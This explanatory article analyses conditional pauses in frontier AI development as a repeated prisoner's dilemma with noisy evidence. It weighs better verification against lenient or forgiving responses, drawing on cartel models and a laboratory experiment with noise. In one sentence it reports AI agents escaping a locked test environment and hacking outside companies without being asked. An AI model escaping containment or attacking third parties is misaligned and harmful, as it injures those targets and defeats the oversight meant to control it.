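# Better verification or lenient responses when evidence on an AI pause is noisy

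## What is the choice, and why would an AI pause face it?

A conditional pause is a halt in frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) that each party maintains only as long as the others do. The parties might be companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or governments such as those of the United States and China. None of them can see everything the others do, so each has to decide how to interpret partial evidence and how quickly to act on it.

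Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed to a pause that lets them keep running their existing models for customers but not train new ones. In the third month, A learns that one of B's data centres is drawing more power than usual and that several of B's senior researchers have cancelled their leave. A secret training run would explain both facts, but so would a surge in customer use combined with a serious software fault. A can restart its own training, but if B is innocent, A will be the one that broke the pause. It can wait for another month's evidence, but if B is guilty, B gains another month of training. Or it can investigate by asking B for an explanation or an inspection, which also takes time and may settle nothing.

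### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

No group of rival developers had agreed to a conditional pause by early December 2026, though many of their leaders had supported some kind of collective slowdown. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier on purpose. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made the letter easier to sign, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. A later copy of the letter has 1,386 names and a comment from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that the idea works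 only if countries do it together.

Chief executives joined the discussion in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, cited a Bloomberg report that Sam Altman of OpenAI had talked to his staff about a voluntary pause that the company would coordinate with rival labs. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed its direction within nine hours.

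Amodei and Altman endorsed something narrower than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The only step he committed his own company to was giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei left limits on the speed of progress to joint action among companies in democratic countries and, harder still, with authoritarian governments. He also wrote that democracies could slow down by themselves only as far as US companies' lead over China allows. Beyond that, he argued in a passage that Berkowitz quoted, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Critics such as the former Trump official David Sacks thought that any slowdown would let adversaries catch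 up.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still held that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and most general stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (passage reproduced on the forum LessWrong in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With leads that short, a month spent waiting on doubtful evidence is a substantial loss.

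Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that the delay would set dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, given that Anthropic's research continues during it. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard for a deal with China. They would resume only if the deal fails and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless. This proposal is the closest of those now in circulation to a conditional pause.

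Anthropic had already stopped promising to restrain itself unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME, as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026), announcing the change, also cited ambiguous results from its tests of dangerous capabilities, a political climate that had turned against regulation, and the possibility that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible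 to achieve.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has or expects to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level has strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay if necessary. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether either case applies. It may pause in other circumstances but does not promise to, so when it knows little about its competitors, it has not committed to any delay.

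OpenAI has since made a similar argument. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, the company wants all labs to accept common limits because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind.

### Why rivals might keep a pause that either could break

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but a lab or country that slows alone risks defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In an AI pause, cooperating means keeping the pause and defecting means breaching it.

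A small example shows the structure. Say that a party which keeps the pause for a month gives its rival a benefit b, in safety and in relief from the race, and bears a cost c in lost progress. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs for the month are these, A's first:

| | B keeps the pause | B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the pause** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A breaches** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps the pause, A gets 3 by breaching and 2 by keeping it. If B breaches, A gets 0 by breaching and −1 by keeping the pause. B faces the same payoffs. So if they play only once, both breach and get 0, though each would have got 2 if both had kept the pause. The benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is 3 in this example. The higher it is, the more both gain from cooperating.

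In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same players meet round after round, and each can base its next move on what the other did before. Suppose both parties will keep the pause until the first breach and then abandon it for good, and let w be the chance, after any month, that another month follows. A party that always keeps the pause can expect 1/(1 − w) months with a payoff of 2 each. A party that breaches gets 3 once and 0 from then on. Keeping the pause is at least as good if 2/(1 − w) ≥ 3, so w must be at least 1/3. For other payoffs of this kind, the condition is w ≥ c/b. Two selfish rivals can therefore sustain a pause if they expect to keep dealing with each other and have enough to gain from the pause.

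Cooperation depends on there being a later round that matters. If both players know which round is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Because both expect this, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. A secret advance large enough to settle the race would act as a last round, because no later punishment could make up for it. Much therefore depends on the response window, which is the time between a secret advance and the point at which responding no longer restores the other side's position.

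A party might instead be convinced that racing would endanger itself as much as anyone else. It would then gain nothing by breaching the pause while its rival complied, and would restart only if it feared the rival already had. A pause between two such parties should be easier to keep, but a misleading piece of evidence could still end it.

### Alarms, errors and rules for answering them

The sums above also assume that each party sees correctly what the other has done. In practice, each party sees alarms, which are pieces of evidence suggesting that a rival has breached the pause. A breach is any development that the pause forbids, whether deliberate or accidental. If the parties review their evidence at regular intervals, say once a month, two numbers describe its quality. The false alarm rate is the chance per review that a compliant party sets off an alarm, and the detection rate is the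 chance per review that a breaching party does. A breach that sets off no alarm is a missed breach. With a detection rate of 70%, a breach has a 30% chance of being missed at any one review.

Noise can affect what a party does or only what its rival sees. In the first case, called an execution error, a player who meant to cooperate defects. For example, a junior team might start a training run over a weekend without permission. An AI system could also cause such an error. In July 2026, as Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, and Amodei noted that nobody had asked them to attack those targets.

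In an observation error, a player cooperates but appears to the other side to have defected. For example, an analyst watching a data centre from outside might mistake heavy customer use for a training run. Some kinds of pause would make this mistake more likely. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the US government could enforce a temporary pause by making companies use all their computing power to run models for outside users. A data centre that complied with this rule could be as busy as it was before the pause.

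The two cases need different remedies. Better evidence would show a rival that the activity at the busy data centre did not breach the pause, but it would confirm that the junior team's run did. The pause would then survive only if the rival tolerated the breach, perhaps because it also had good evidence of who ordered the run and how quickly the company shut it down.

It also matters who sees the signal. Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, as they would if a single inspectorate sent everyone the same report. Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own signal, as national intelligence services do. Private monitoring adds a difficulty because a developer may not know that it has set off a false alarm. When its rival restarts training in response, the restart looks like an unprovoked breach.

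As for the response, leniency means continuing to cooperate after a first apparent defection, and forgiveness means returning to cooperation after having punished. In the opening case, A is lenient if it stays paused after the odd power readings. It is forgiving if it restarts, later sees B holding still, and stops again. A player can have either trait without the other, as the rules that researchers most often study make plain:

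| Rule | What the player does | Lenient? | Forgiving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates at first, then copies whatever the other appeared to do in the previous round | No | Yes |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Defects only after two apparent defections in a row, and cooperates again once the other appears to | Yes | Yes |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the first apparent defection, then defects for good | No | No |
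| Lenient grim | Cooperates until it sees a fixed number of apparent defections in a row, at least two, then defects for good | Yes | No |
| Always defect | Defects in every round, whatever the other does | No | No |

Real parties have more than two moves. They can ask questions, demand an inspection or restart part of their work. An inspection produces better evidence, but it works only if somebody is willing to wait for the result. Better evidence costs money and requires rivals to give access to people they may not trust. A slower response costs little to set up, but the leaders on each side have to persuade their own people to wait while a competitor may be pulling ahead. Because money and political effort are limited, anyone who wants a conditional pause to last has to decide whether to put them into better evidence or slower responses.

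## How does each remedy protect a pause, and what does it give up?

Suppose B is considering a secret breach that would last until the next review. It would gain something now, g, but A might respond, for example by restarting its own training. Let q1 be the chance that A responds if B breaches, and q0 the chance that A responds even though B complied. L is what B loses once A responds. The last term, δ, is a number between 0 and 1: the weight that B gives to the next review period compared with this one, including the chance that there will be a next one. By breaching, B gains g and raises its chance of losing L from q0 to q1. The breach does not pay when

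g ≤ δ(q1 − q0)L

This is the deterrence condition. It depends on the gap between q1 and q0, not on q1 alone, because B risks a response even when it complies. If A restarted training after every review, B would face the same response whether it complied or not, so the threat would not deter a breach.

More accurate evidence widens the gap between q0, the chance of punishing an innocent rival, and q1, the chance of punishing a guilty one. Leniency lowers both, since a party that waits for more alarms is less likely to punish at all. Whether that helps or harms deterrence depends on the numbers.

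### A pause with quarterly reviews

Suppose A reviews its evidence about B every quarter, with a false alarm rate of 1/8, and a response ends the pause permanently. Suppose also that errors at different reviews are independent, which would not be true if, for example, one long software fault set off several alarms.

If A responds to the first alarm, a compliant pair gets through eight reviews, or two years, only if none of them produces a false alarm. The chance of that is (7/8)^8, about 34%. If A responds only to two alarms in a row, the chance is about 90%. To see why, let S(n) be the chance that the pause survives n reviews. Either the latest review was quiet, or it produced an alarm and the one before was quiet, so

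S(n) = (7/8) S(n − 1) + (1/8)(7/8) S(n − 2)

with S(0) = S(1) = 1. Working up to eight reviews gives S(8) = 0.904. To do as well while still responding to the first alarm, A would need a false alarm rate near 1.25%, because (1 − 0.0125)^8 is also about 0.904. Waiting for a second alarm therefore protects an innocent pair as well as a tenfold gain in accuracy would. These figures count only alarms about B. If B watches A in the same way, the chances fall to about 12% with the first-alarm rule and 82% with the two-alarm rule.

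Requiring two alarms in a row slows the response to a real breach. If each review detects a breach with probability d, the expected wait is 1/d reviews for the first alarm and (1 + d)/d² reviews for two in a row.

| Detection rate | Expected wait, first alarm | Expected wait, two alarms in a row | Chance of no response within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7/8 | 1.14 reviews | 2.45 reviews | under 0.1% against 4% |
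| 1/2 | 2 reviews | 6 reviews | 6% against 50% |

With good detection, leniency delays a response by about four months. With a detection rate of 1/2, the delay is a year, and B has an even chance of training for its first year without any response. How much harm this does depends on the response window. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) argues that this window may shrink during a pause as computing power grows.

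The effect on deterrence is easiest to see for a breach that lasts two reviews. Starting from a clean record and counting only those two reviews, the chances of a response are:

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | A responds to | q0 | q1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 7/8 | the first alarm | 23% | 98% | 75 points |
| 1/8 | 7/8 | two in a row | 2% | 77% | 75 points |
| 1.25% | 7/8 | the first alarm | 2% | 98% | 96 points |
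| 1/8 | 1/2 | the first alarm | 23% | 75% | 52 points |
| 1/8 | 1/2 | two in a row | 2% | 25% | 23 points |

When the detection rate is 7/8, leniency lowers q0 and q1 by the same amount and so doesn't change the gap between them, but when the rate is 1/2, it more than halves the gap. Leniency therefore adds more waiting time and weakens deterrence more for a party with weak detection.

L also changes, because B loses little from the end of a pause that a false alarm would probably have ended soon anyway. In the earlier example, with payoffs now counted per quarter, each side gets 2 while both comply and 0 once the pause has ended, and a party that breaches while the other complies gets an extra 1. With δ = 0.95, the pause is worth about 12 to B if A responds to the first alarm. It is worth about 32 if A waits for two alarms in a row, and about the same if A responds to the first alarm but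 the false alarm rate is 1.25%.

Leniency is worse at deterring a breach that lasts a single quarter, even though it gives B more to lose. After a quiet review, such a breach can at most leave B one alarm away from a response. That position lowers the pause's value to B by only about 3.4, from 31.9 to 28.6. The breach makes B 75 percentage points more likely to end up there, so the expected loss is 0.95 × 0.75 × 3.4, or about 2.4. The expected loss is 8.4 under the first-alarm rule and about 26 with the more accurate evidence. Since B's gain in the example is only 1, B complies in all three cases. If the gain were 5, B would breach under the lenient rule and comply under the other two. With a detection rate of 1/2, the lenient rule would deter gains only up to 1.2.

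In this example, leniency protects a pause and gives up little if neither side much wants to break it. If training secretly for one quarter is worth a lot, a party needs accurate evidence or a quick response.

More accurate evidence does not help with execution errors, such as the junior team's weekend run. Suppose B makes such an error in 5% of quarters, each error is over by the next review, and A's evidence is perfect. If A responded to the first error, the pause would have a 66% chance of lasting eight reviews. If A waited for two in a row before responding, the chance would be 98%.

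### Why a party might have to punish an innocent rival

If A responds quickly but excuses B whenever B was probably innocent, the pause can still fail. Green and Porter (1984) showed why in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. They modelled a cartel of firms that agree to restrict their output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce, and the price also moves with demand, which no firm observes directly. A low price could therefore mean that a firm has overproduced or that demand has fallen.

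The firms agree on a trigger price. They restrict output until the price falls below it, then produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed number of periods before restricting output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately, but it also raises the chance that the price will fall below the trigger and reduce everyone's profits for a time. The cartel holds when the immediate gain and the expected loss balance, which is another form of the deterrence condition.

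In this equilibrium no firm ever cheats. Every firm knows that the others had no reason to, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand caused it. They still have to carry out the punishment, because cheating would become profitable if they excused low prices on the ground that nobody had cheated. Green and Porter illustrate this with a trade association that publishes prices weekly. If the trigger has a 2.5% chance of being reached in any normal week and each punishment lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one punishment a year, even though no firm cheats. Green and Porter thought that American railways in the 1880s fitted the model quite well.

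For a pause, this means that A cannot announce that it will excuse every alarm that good reasoning attributes to error. It can do what the firms do and keep the punishment short. Adapted to the quarterly example, their formula for the value of the pause is

V = 2 / (1 − δ + (δ − δ^T) q0)

where both sides race for T − 1 quarters after an alarm and then pause again, and q0 is the false alarm rate of 1/8. If they never pause again, V is the 12 found above. If they race for a single quarter, V is about 36, and the threat still deters one-quarter gains up to about 1.3. By this measure forgiveness does better than either leniency or a tenfold gain in accuracy, so long as the temptation is small. The two sides would, however, spend about one quarter in nine racing although neither had breached.

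That result assumes that punishment has little lasting effect, which fits cartels better than AI. Firms can raise their prices again after a price war, with little lasting change. But if two developers race for a quarter, both keep what they have trained and learned, and one may have gained more than the other. If racing creates a lasting danger or gives one developer a lasting lead, V is lower than the value from the formula.

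Green and Porter name four conditions for their model to fit an industry: the industry is stable over time; firms can vary only their output, so they cannot single out a suspect for punishment; all firms watch the same signal; and that signal reflects conduct imperfectly. AI development is not stable, since the gain from a breach may grow from one quarter to the next. Governments may not watch the same signal if each relies on its own intelligence service. Being unable to single out a suspect matters less between two parties, though a party that can demand an inspection or impose a limited penalty has options that firms in the model lack.

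They also mention another way to reduce punishment, which is for the best cartel of this kind to give up some profit in normal times so that it needs fewer or shorter price wars. The AI counterpart might be a pause with milder terms, which would allow some training and so leave less to gain from a breach.

### What more accurate evidence can and cannot guarantee

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, proved that a more informative signal enlarges the set of outcomes that players can sustain in equilibrium. The paper uses the statistician David Blackwell's definition, under which one signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can reproduce the second.

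*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) explains that players with a good signal can always agree to treat it as a worse one, so they can still do whatever the worse one allowed. In the quarterly example, suppose an inspectorate lowers the false alarm rate from 12.5% to 1.25% while the detection rate stays at 7/8. The parties could recreate the old evidence with a public lottery that cancelled about 1.6% of alarms and added an alarm after about 11% of quiet reviews. They could therefore still keep any pause that was possible with the old evidence.

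The larger set includes worse outcomes as well as better ones. *Information in Repeated Games* (2005), a blog post by a former student of Kandori, notes that in a market of the Green and Porter type, less noise improves the best equilibrium and makes the most severe punishment harsher. Harsher punishment helps a pause because it raises L, the loss that deters a breach. But Kandori's theorem does not predict which outcome the players will reach. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, also point out that the theorem is qualitative, so it does not estimate how much a given improvement is worth.

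Many changes to monitoring fall outside the theorem. Suppose A's analysts become stricter about what they call an alarm, and the false alarm rate falls from 12.5% to 1.25% while the detection rate falls from 87.5% to 50%. Adding noise to the evidence from either standard cannot reproduce the evidence from the other, so the theorem does not rank them. Monitors of an AI pause would often face this choice, because the easiest way to reduce false alarms is to ignore weak evidence.

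The theorem also requires public signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky stress that under private monitoring, nothing can force a party to act on a noisier version of what it alone has seen. They found that better information can then make cooperation harder, because it helps a party choose when to cheat. In their model, firms divide up a market and each stays out of the others' territory. A firm can keep to that agreement without knowing the details of its rivals' sales, but it can use those details to judge when entering their territory would be most profitable.

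Some real cartels seem to have understood this. Members of the isostatic graphite cartel passed round a calculator and each secretly entered its sales, so they learned only the total. Other cartels sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only aggregates. Inspections of an AI pause could carry a similar risk if A learned from them how much spare computing power B had, or how long B would need to catch up after a breach. An inspectorate that reported only whether each side had complied would reveal less, though the parties would have to trust its judgement.

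### Pooling several reviews before judging

Cooperation can also depend on when the parties learn the results of monitoring. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares making players more patient, letting them change their actions more often, and reporting accumulated information sooner. These three changes are equivalent when monitoring is perfect. Under imperfect monitoring, greater patience still helps, but quicker changes of action and quicker reports can make cooperation harder if the players are already patient.

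The quarterly example shows how a delay can help. To deter a breach at all, A must threaten a loss of at least g/(δ(q1 − q0)). A compliant B suffers that loss with probability q0, so the expected cost of deterrence to an innocent party is at least

g / (q1/q0 − 1) per review

With q1 = 7/8 and q0 = 1/8, this loss is g/6. A milder punishment would make the breach worthwhile, and a harsher one would only add to the loss. More accurate evidence reduces the loss, to g/69 if the false alarm rate is 1.25%.

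Suppose that the inspectorate holds its results for half a year and A responds only if both quarters produced an alarm. The chance of a response is 1/64 if B complies and 7/64 if B breaches in one of the two quarters. Ignoring discounting within the half-year, A must now threaten a loss of about 10.7g, where 1.3g was enough before. But a compliant B suffers this loss so rarely that its expected loss is g/6 per half-year, half of what it was before. Pooling three quarters would cut the expected loss to a third of its original level.

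However, the threatened loss soon becomes too large to be credible. Pooling evidence over three quarters would require a loss of about 85g. With g = 1, the whole pause is worth at most 40 to B, even if no false alarm ever ends it, so the two sides have nothing that large to withdraw and could pool evidence over two quarters at most.

B must also not learn the first quarter's result before it decides what to do in the second. If it knew that the first quarter had been quiet, it could breach in the second without any risk of a response until the next half-year began. Delayed reporting prevents this, but it is hard to arrange in an AI pause, because B might learn from an inspector's questions that it has set off an alarm. A rolling rule of two alarms in a row is less exposed to this problem than fixed half-years, because an alarm in the second quarter still counts towards the third. But it gives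 B more information than the pooled reports would, so it deters less after a quiet review.

According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, Pearce and colleagues also considered only equilibria in which both players always act alike, even when they punish. Chan and Zhang (2019), in *Self-Evident Events and the Value of Linking*, later worked out the average loss players must accept over a long series of rounds under any kind of monitoring, including private monitoring. How much players can reduce this loss by linking rounds depends on what becomes self-evident to them at the end of each round.

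### How poor can the evidence be?

None of these response rules can dispense with evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a general form of the deterrence condition that covers every equilibrium, with public or private signals:

gain from cheating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs )

Detectability measures how much the distribution of signals differs between when a player cheats and when it complies. The variance of payoffs appears because evidence can deter cheating only if payoffs depend on it. When signals are noisy, the payoffs of players who comply also vary with the evidence. The punishment of innocent firms in Green and Porter's cartel model is one example of this much more general effect.

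Patience can make up for poor detectability, but the patience needed rises steeply as signals become less accurate. In a prisoner's dilemma with one signal about each player, correct with probability π, detectability is (2π − 1)²/(π(1 − π)). It is about 5.1 when signals are correct 87.5% of the time, 1.3 at 75% and 0.04 at 55%. To make up for the fall from 87.5% to 55%, the players would have to discount the future at less than a hundredth of the original rate. If detectability is very small compared with the discount rate, 1 − δ, no response rule, lenient or strict, can sustain much cooperation. If it is very large compared with that rate and the signals are public, players can come close to full cooperation despite errors in the evidence.

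## Do lenient responses pay off in experiments with noise?

In the quarterly example, leniency protects two innocent parties but makes a guilty one harder to deter. Which effect matters more depends partly on how people behave once accidents begin, which experiments can measure. In the experiment closest to a two-party pause, reported in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 volunteers played a repeated prisoner's dilemma at a Harvard laboratory.

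### A game in which moves go wrong

Two players at separate computers chose between options that the instructions called A and B. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the other player 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session, so the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4. After each round, the same pair played again with probability 7/8. Otherwise the interaction ended and the computer paired each player with someone they had not met before. Most people played around 11 interactions, which lasted about eight rounds on average. Players earned a dollar for every 30 points and took home $22 on average, including $10 for turning up.

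In the main sessions, with 278 of the volunteers, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. (The other 106 played at b/c = 4 with fewer errors or none.) Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but they saw only the other player's actual move, not the intended one. These were execution errors, so a reversed move changed both players' earnings just as a deliberate one would.

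An error probability of 1/8 equals the false alarm rate in the quarterly example. If both players gave up for good at the first defection, cooperation would have about a 12% chance of lasting eight rounds, even if both always meant to cooperate. Tit-for-tat forgives, but it also copes badly with accidents. If the computer turns one of A's cooperative moves into a defection, B copies that defection in the next round while A copies B's cooperation. They then swap roles every round until another accident breaks the pattern. At b/c = 4, each averages 3 points a round instead of 6. Two players using tit-for-two-tats would lose cooperation only in the round with the accident.

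Errors also reduce the number of ratios at which cooperation is possible in theory. Without errors, cooperation could be an equilibrium at all four, because w is 7/8 and c/b is at most 2/3, which satisfies w ≥ c/b. With errors, it can still be an equilibrium when b/c is 2, 2.5 or 4. At 1.5, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect, because under any other pair of rules at least one player could gain by switching.

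### What the players did

These figures come from each session's last four interactions, by which time the players had had some practice:

| b/c | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, all rounds | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 54% | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 75% | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 79% | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 76% | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Fudenberg and colleagues measured leniency as the share of cases in which a player kept cooperating in the round after the other player defected, when both had always cooperated before that. For b/c = 1.5, they report 29% in their table but 17% in their text. Both figures are less than half of those at the higher ratios. They measured forgiveness as the share of cases in which a player who began by cooperating, then defected after the other player did, went back to cooperating.

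Leniency jumps as the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) rises from 1.5 to 2, where cooperation becomes possible in theory, and then stays level. Forgiveness rises only between 2 and 2.5. So at b/c = 2, most players were willing to overlook one defection, but few returned to cooperating once they had started to punish.

### How to infer a rule from a series of moves

A player who cooperates after a defection might be using tit-for-two-tats or lenient grim, or might always cooperate. To distinguish between such rules, Fudenberg and colleagues listed 20 of them. Some came from theory, but they added most of the lenient ones after reading players' descriptions of their own play in a questionnaire. Many players said they gave an opponent the benefit of the doubt after a first defection.

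They then assumed that each player had one rule and followed it except for occasional slips, which happen with probability ε at each choice. If a player's choices match rule s on m occasions and depart from it on n, the probability of those choices under that rule is

L(s) = (1 − ε)^m × ε^n

Suppose a player cooperates for three rounds, sees the other player defect for the first time, and cooperates again. Tit-for-two-tats predicts all four choices, while tit-for-tat wrongly predicts that the player defects in the last round. If ε, the chance of a slip, is 10%, the choices are nine times as probable under tit-for-two-tats. Four interactions of eight rounds give about 32 choices per player, which is usually enough to tell the common rules apart. The last step is to find the value of ε and the mix of rules across all players that make all the observed choices most probable. The estimates imply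 that players slipped in roughly 9 to 12% of their choices.

Errors help this method because accidental defections show how players respond to defection. In a game without errors, two people who cooperated in every round would never reveal this. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested the method on simulated players whose rules they knew, and it gave good estimates of the share of players using each rule when that share was at least 5%.

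At b/c = 1.5, the most common rules were always defect (29% of players), tit-for-tat (19%) and grim trigger (14%). Only 18% of players used lenient rules, compared with 60 to 63% at the three higher ratios. At b/c = 2, most lenient players used a version of lenient grim, which stops cooperating permanently after two or three consecutive rounds with a defection. At b/c = 4, the most common cooperative rule was tit-for-two-tats (20%), followed by a harsher variant that punishes for two rounds after two consecutive defections (12%).

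No rule had a share above 30% in any of these sessions, and always defect remained common even at b/c = 4 (23%), where it did badly. In those sessions, 16% of people defected in more than 85% of all their rounds, so they had little chance to find out that they would have earned more by cooperating.

### Where leniency paid

From the estimated mix of rules, Fudenberg and colleagues simulated what each rule would earn against the players actually present. The table shows expected points per interaction for seven of the rules:

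| Rule | b/c = 1.5 | b/c = 2 | b/c = 2.5 | b/c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
| Grim trigger | 3.02 | 8.40 | 12.33 | 23.99 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 1.53 | 8.69 | 14.65 | 29.67 |
| Two punishments after two defections | 1.86 | 8.89 | 14.72 | 29.62 |
| Lenient grim (two rounds) | 2.37 | 9.03 | 13.98 | 27.90 |
| Lenient grim (three rounds) | 1.79 | 9.02 | 14.67 | 29.23 |

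Among the rules people used, lenient ones earned the most only when the gains from cooperation were large enough. At b/c = 1.5, always defecting earned the most, and tit-for-two-tats earned less than half as much. At each higher ratio, the best-earning rule that people used was lenient: lenient grim at 2, the two-punishment variant at 2.5 and tit-for-two-tats at 4. Some rules that open with a defection would have earned slightly more, but nobody played them.

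The table also shows that at b/c = 2, always defecting earned only about 6% less than the best lenient rule. The players whom the method classed as always defecting actually earned about as much as everyone else at that ratio. The gap became large only at ratios of 2.5 and 4, where those players earned 0.4 and 0.9 points a round less than the rest.

Tit-for-tat, which is forgiving but not lenient, came within 4% of the best rule at all three higher b/c ratios, and within 1% at 2.5. The estimated shares behind these payoffs have standard errors of up to eight percentage points, so differences that small are not reliable. Grim trigger, which is neither lenient nor forgiving, earned 7% less than the best rule at b/c = 2, 16% less at 2.5 and 19% less at 4. Players lost the most by ending cooperation for good over a single defection. A party to a pause that cannot politically overlook a first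 alarm could therefore still avoid most of that loss if it were willing to resume the pause afterwards. Tit-for-tat's good result depended on the other players, though, because most of the cooperative players it met were lenient and did not retaliate in turn.

Leniency failed at b/c = 1.5 for two reasons. Full cooperation was worth 1 point a round to each player, compared with 6 points at b/c = 4, so players had less to gain by preserving it. Also, 43% of players at b/c = 1.5 used rules that open with a defection, so a defection was more likely to be deliberate.

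The timing of a defection matters for the same reason. At b/c = 4, about 23% of players always defected and the rest started out cooperating. Assuming players departed from their strategies only by accident, a defection in the first round had only a 32% chance of being an accident. For a defection in the second round after cooperation in the first, the chance was 77%, and after two cooperative rounds it was 96%. This is a reason to respond more gently to a first alarm after a long clean record than to one in the opening month of a pause. The reason is weaker if the gain from a breach grows with time, because a party that complied honestly at first may later change its mind.

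Kindness does not seem to explain why people were lenient. At the end of each session, the players played a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with a stranger. Those who gave more were no more likely to overlook a defection. Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that people were lenient for strategic reasons, which makes the result more relevant to companies and governments that feel no goodwill towards each other.

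A lenient rule can be an equilibrium. At b/c = 4, if both players use the two-round version of lenient grim, neither gains by switching to another rule as long as the error rate is between about 3% and 28%. Without errors, a player could safely defect once, because the rule doesn't punish a single defection. When errors are frequent enough, a player who defects on purpose is one accident away from ending cooperation for good, and that risk is enough to deter deliberate defection. The lenient rule in the quarterly example deterred a single-quarter breach in the same way, by leaving B one alarm away from a response.

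### Which result has been replicated

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, repeated 18 experiments, including this one, from two leading economics journals. They published their plans in advance and recruited enough people to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Eleven of the 18 replicated, meaning the new data showed a statistically significant effect in the same direction. On average, the effects were about two-thirds as large as in the originals.

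The experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues was one of the eleven, but the replicators tested only one result from each paper. For this one, they compared the overall level of cooperation at b/c = 1.5 and b/c = 2, and confirmed that people cooperate more when cooperation can be an equilibrium. They did not test whether people are lenient or whether lenient rules earn more. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt. Dreber is an author of both the original paper and the replication, but the replicators published their plans in advance, which limits how much that could matter.

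The evidence that lenient rules earned the most when b/c was 2 or higher, the finding that matters most for a pause, therefore still comes from the original sessions.

### Generosity towards a partner who seems to fall short

Social psychology experiments using a different method support part of that finding. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002), in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, found that noise reduced cooperation when a partner played strict tit-for-tat, and that generosity could counter this effect. A follow-up by Klapwijk and Van Lange (2009), *Promoting Cooperation and Trust in "Noisy" Situations*, replaced the earlier study's coins with a task that took some effort. People at a Dutch university delivered parcels for one another across a virtual city. For every second a trip took, the person delivering earned €0.60 and the sender lost €1.40.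 Delivering a second faster therefore cost the deliverer €0.60 and saved the sender €1.40, a benefit-to-cost ratio of about 2.3. The money was hypothetical, but participants who earned more got more tickets in a raffle for a €15 voucher.

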